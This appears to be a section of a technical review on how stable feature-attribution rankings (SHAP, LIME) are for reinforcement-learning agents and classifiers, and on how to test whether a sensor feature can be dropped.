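If rankings differ between seeds by more than the noise floor, and still differ on a fixed set of states, there is reason to test the agents further. The difference suggests that the training task didn't determine which features an agent should use. Agents that perform equally well now may therefore perform differently when those features no longer match, for example when one tilt sensor sticks. Testing this requires creating such a situation and counting the failures, and a ranking can suggest which situation to try.

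### Consistency doesn't prove that an explanation is right

Hwang and colleagues made SHAP much more consistent by replacing the random background sample with cluster centres. On one credit dataset, though, the resulting scores were about three to eight times as far from the scores computed with the full background data as those from random samples were. In 78% to 90% of comparisons, the top three features differed from those from the full data by more than the study's threshold. This seems to conflict with Engelhardt and colleagues' finding that clustering reduces the error for agents. But the tasks differ, and Engelhardt and colleagues compared their scores with those from a reduced set of 1,000 states, not the full log. Anyone who uses clustering for an agent could check it against the full log for a few states.

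Two methods can also agree because they share an assumption. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports correlations above 0.91 between two methods on three datasets. Both methods explained the same network and used the same rule to choose reference inputs, so the paper doesn't treat their agreement as an independent check. On one of those datasets, LIME and SHAP explanations of the same network had a correlation of −0.137.

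Models that have learned little can still have similar explanations, so agreement alone doesn't show that a model is good. Poiret and colleagues trained models on samples of increasing size and compared their SHAP explanations. Agreement generally improved with more data, and explanations based on fewer than 128 examples were usually too variable to trust. But in some cases the smallest samples produced high agreement and poor predictions, and agreement fell as the sample grew before rising again.

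A change that makes a ranking steadier can make the model less accurate. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) added up to 4,000 columns of random noise to biological data. They enlarged the part of the network that received the noise and shrank the part that didn't. In one version, this kept the ranking of the real features steadier but lowered accuracy on the test data. With larger layers at the start, the same change made the ranking less steady.

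The closest evidence for agents supports the same conclusion. Bensmail cites a 2026 study by Liu in which rules extracted from separately trained reinforcement-learning policies overlapped substantially, although the policies acted differently. Supporting an explanation requires a test that could have contradicted it, such as changing the top-ranked feature in a set of states and checking whether the action changes as predicted.

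### When to drop a feature

A low or unstable rank is not enough to justify dropping a feature. A feature that prevents rare falls can have a low average importance, and a feature's rank may be unstable only because another feature duplicates it. The right test depends on whether the plan is to remove a sensor from an existing agent or to train a new agent without it.

For an existing agent, the test should hide every feature on the list at once, because losing several features together can do serious harm even when losing any one of them does none. It should replace their values with whatever the disconnected sensors would send. It should also count falls separately, because a rare fall hardly changes the average return. If the agent falls in 1% of episodes, there is a 37% chance that 100 test episodes will include no falls. It takes about 300 episodes without a fall to be 95% confident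 that the rate is below 1%.

For a new agent, the fair comparison is between several agents trained with the feature and several trained without it, all for the same amount of training. The developer should decide in advance how much return the saving is worth. Most of the Hopper agents that Engelhardt and colleagues retrained without one feature lost no more than about 18% of the original agent's return. That loss might be acceptable if it avoids the need for an expensive sensor, but not a cheap one. They seem to have trained only one new agent for each missing feature, so part of the loss could be due to the seed.

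Claborne and colleagues tested their rankings by fitting a new classifier to only the top 75%, 50%, 25% or 10% of the features. The same test would work for an agent, but one should also train agents on random subsets of the same size, because almost any large subset will be enough to learn the task if many features are redundant. The ranking has helped only if agents trained on its top features do better than those trained on random subsets.

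The case for dropping a feature is strongest when it scores low in every good agent, its group as a whole also scores low, and agents trained without it do as well in every environment where they will be used. One of two duplicate features can also be dropped if the saving matters more than having a backup. Removing a high-ranked feature and retraining can make the agent more reliable if the feature is a shortcut, like the opponent's paddle in Pong.
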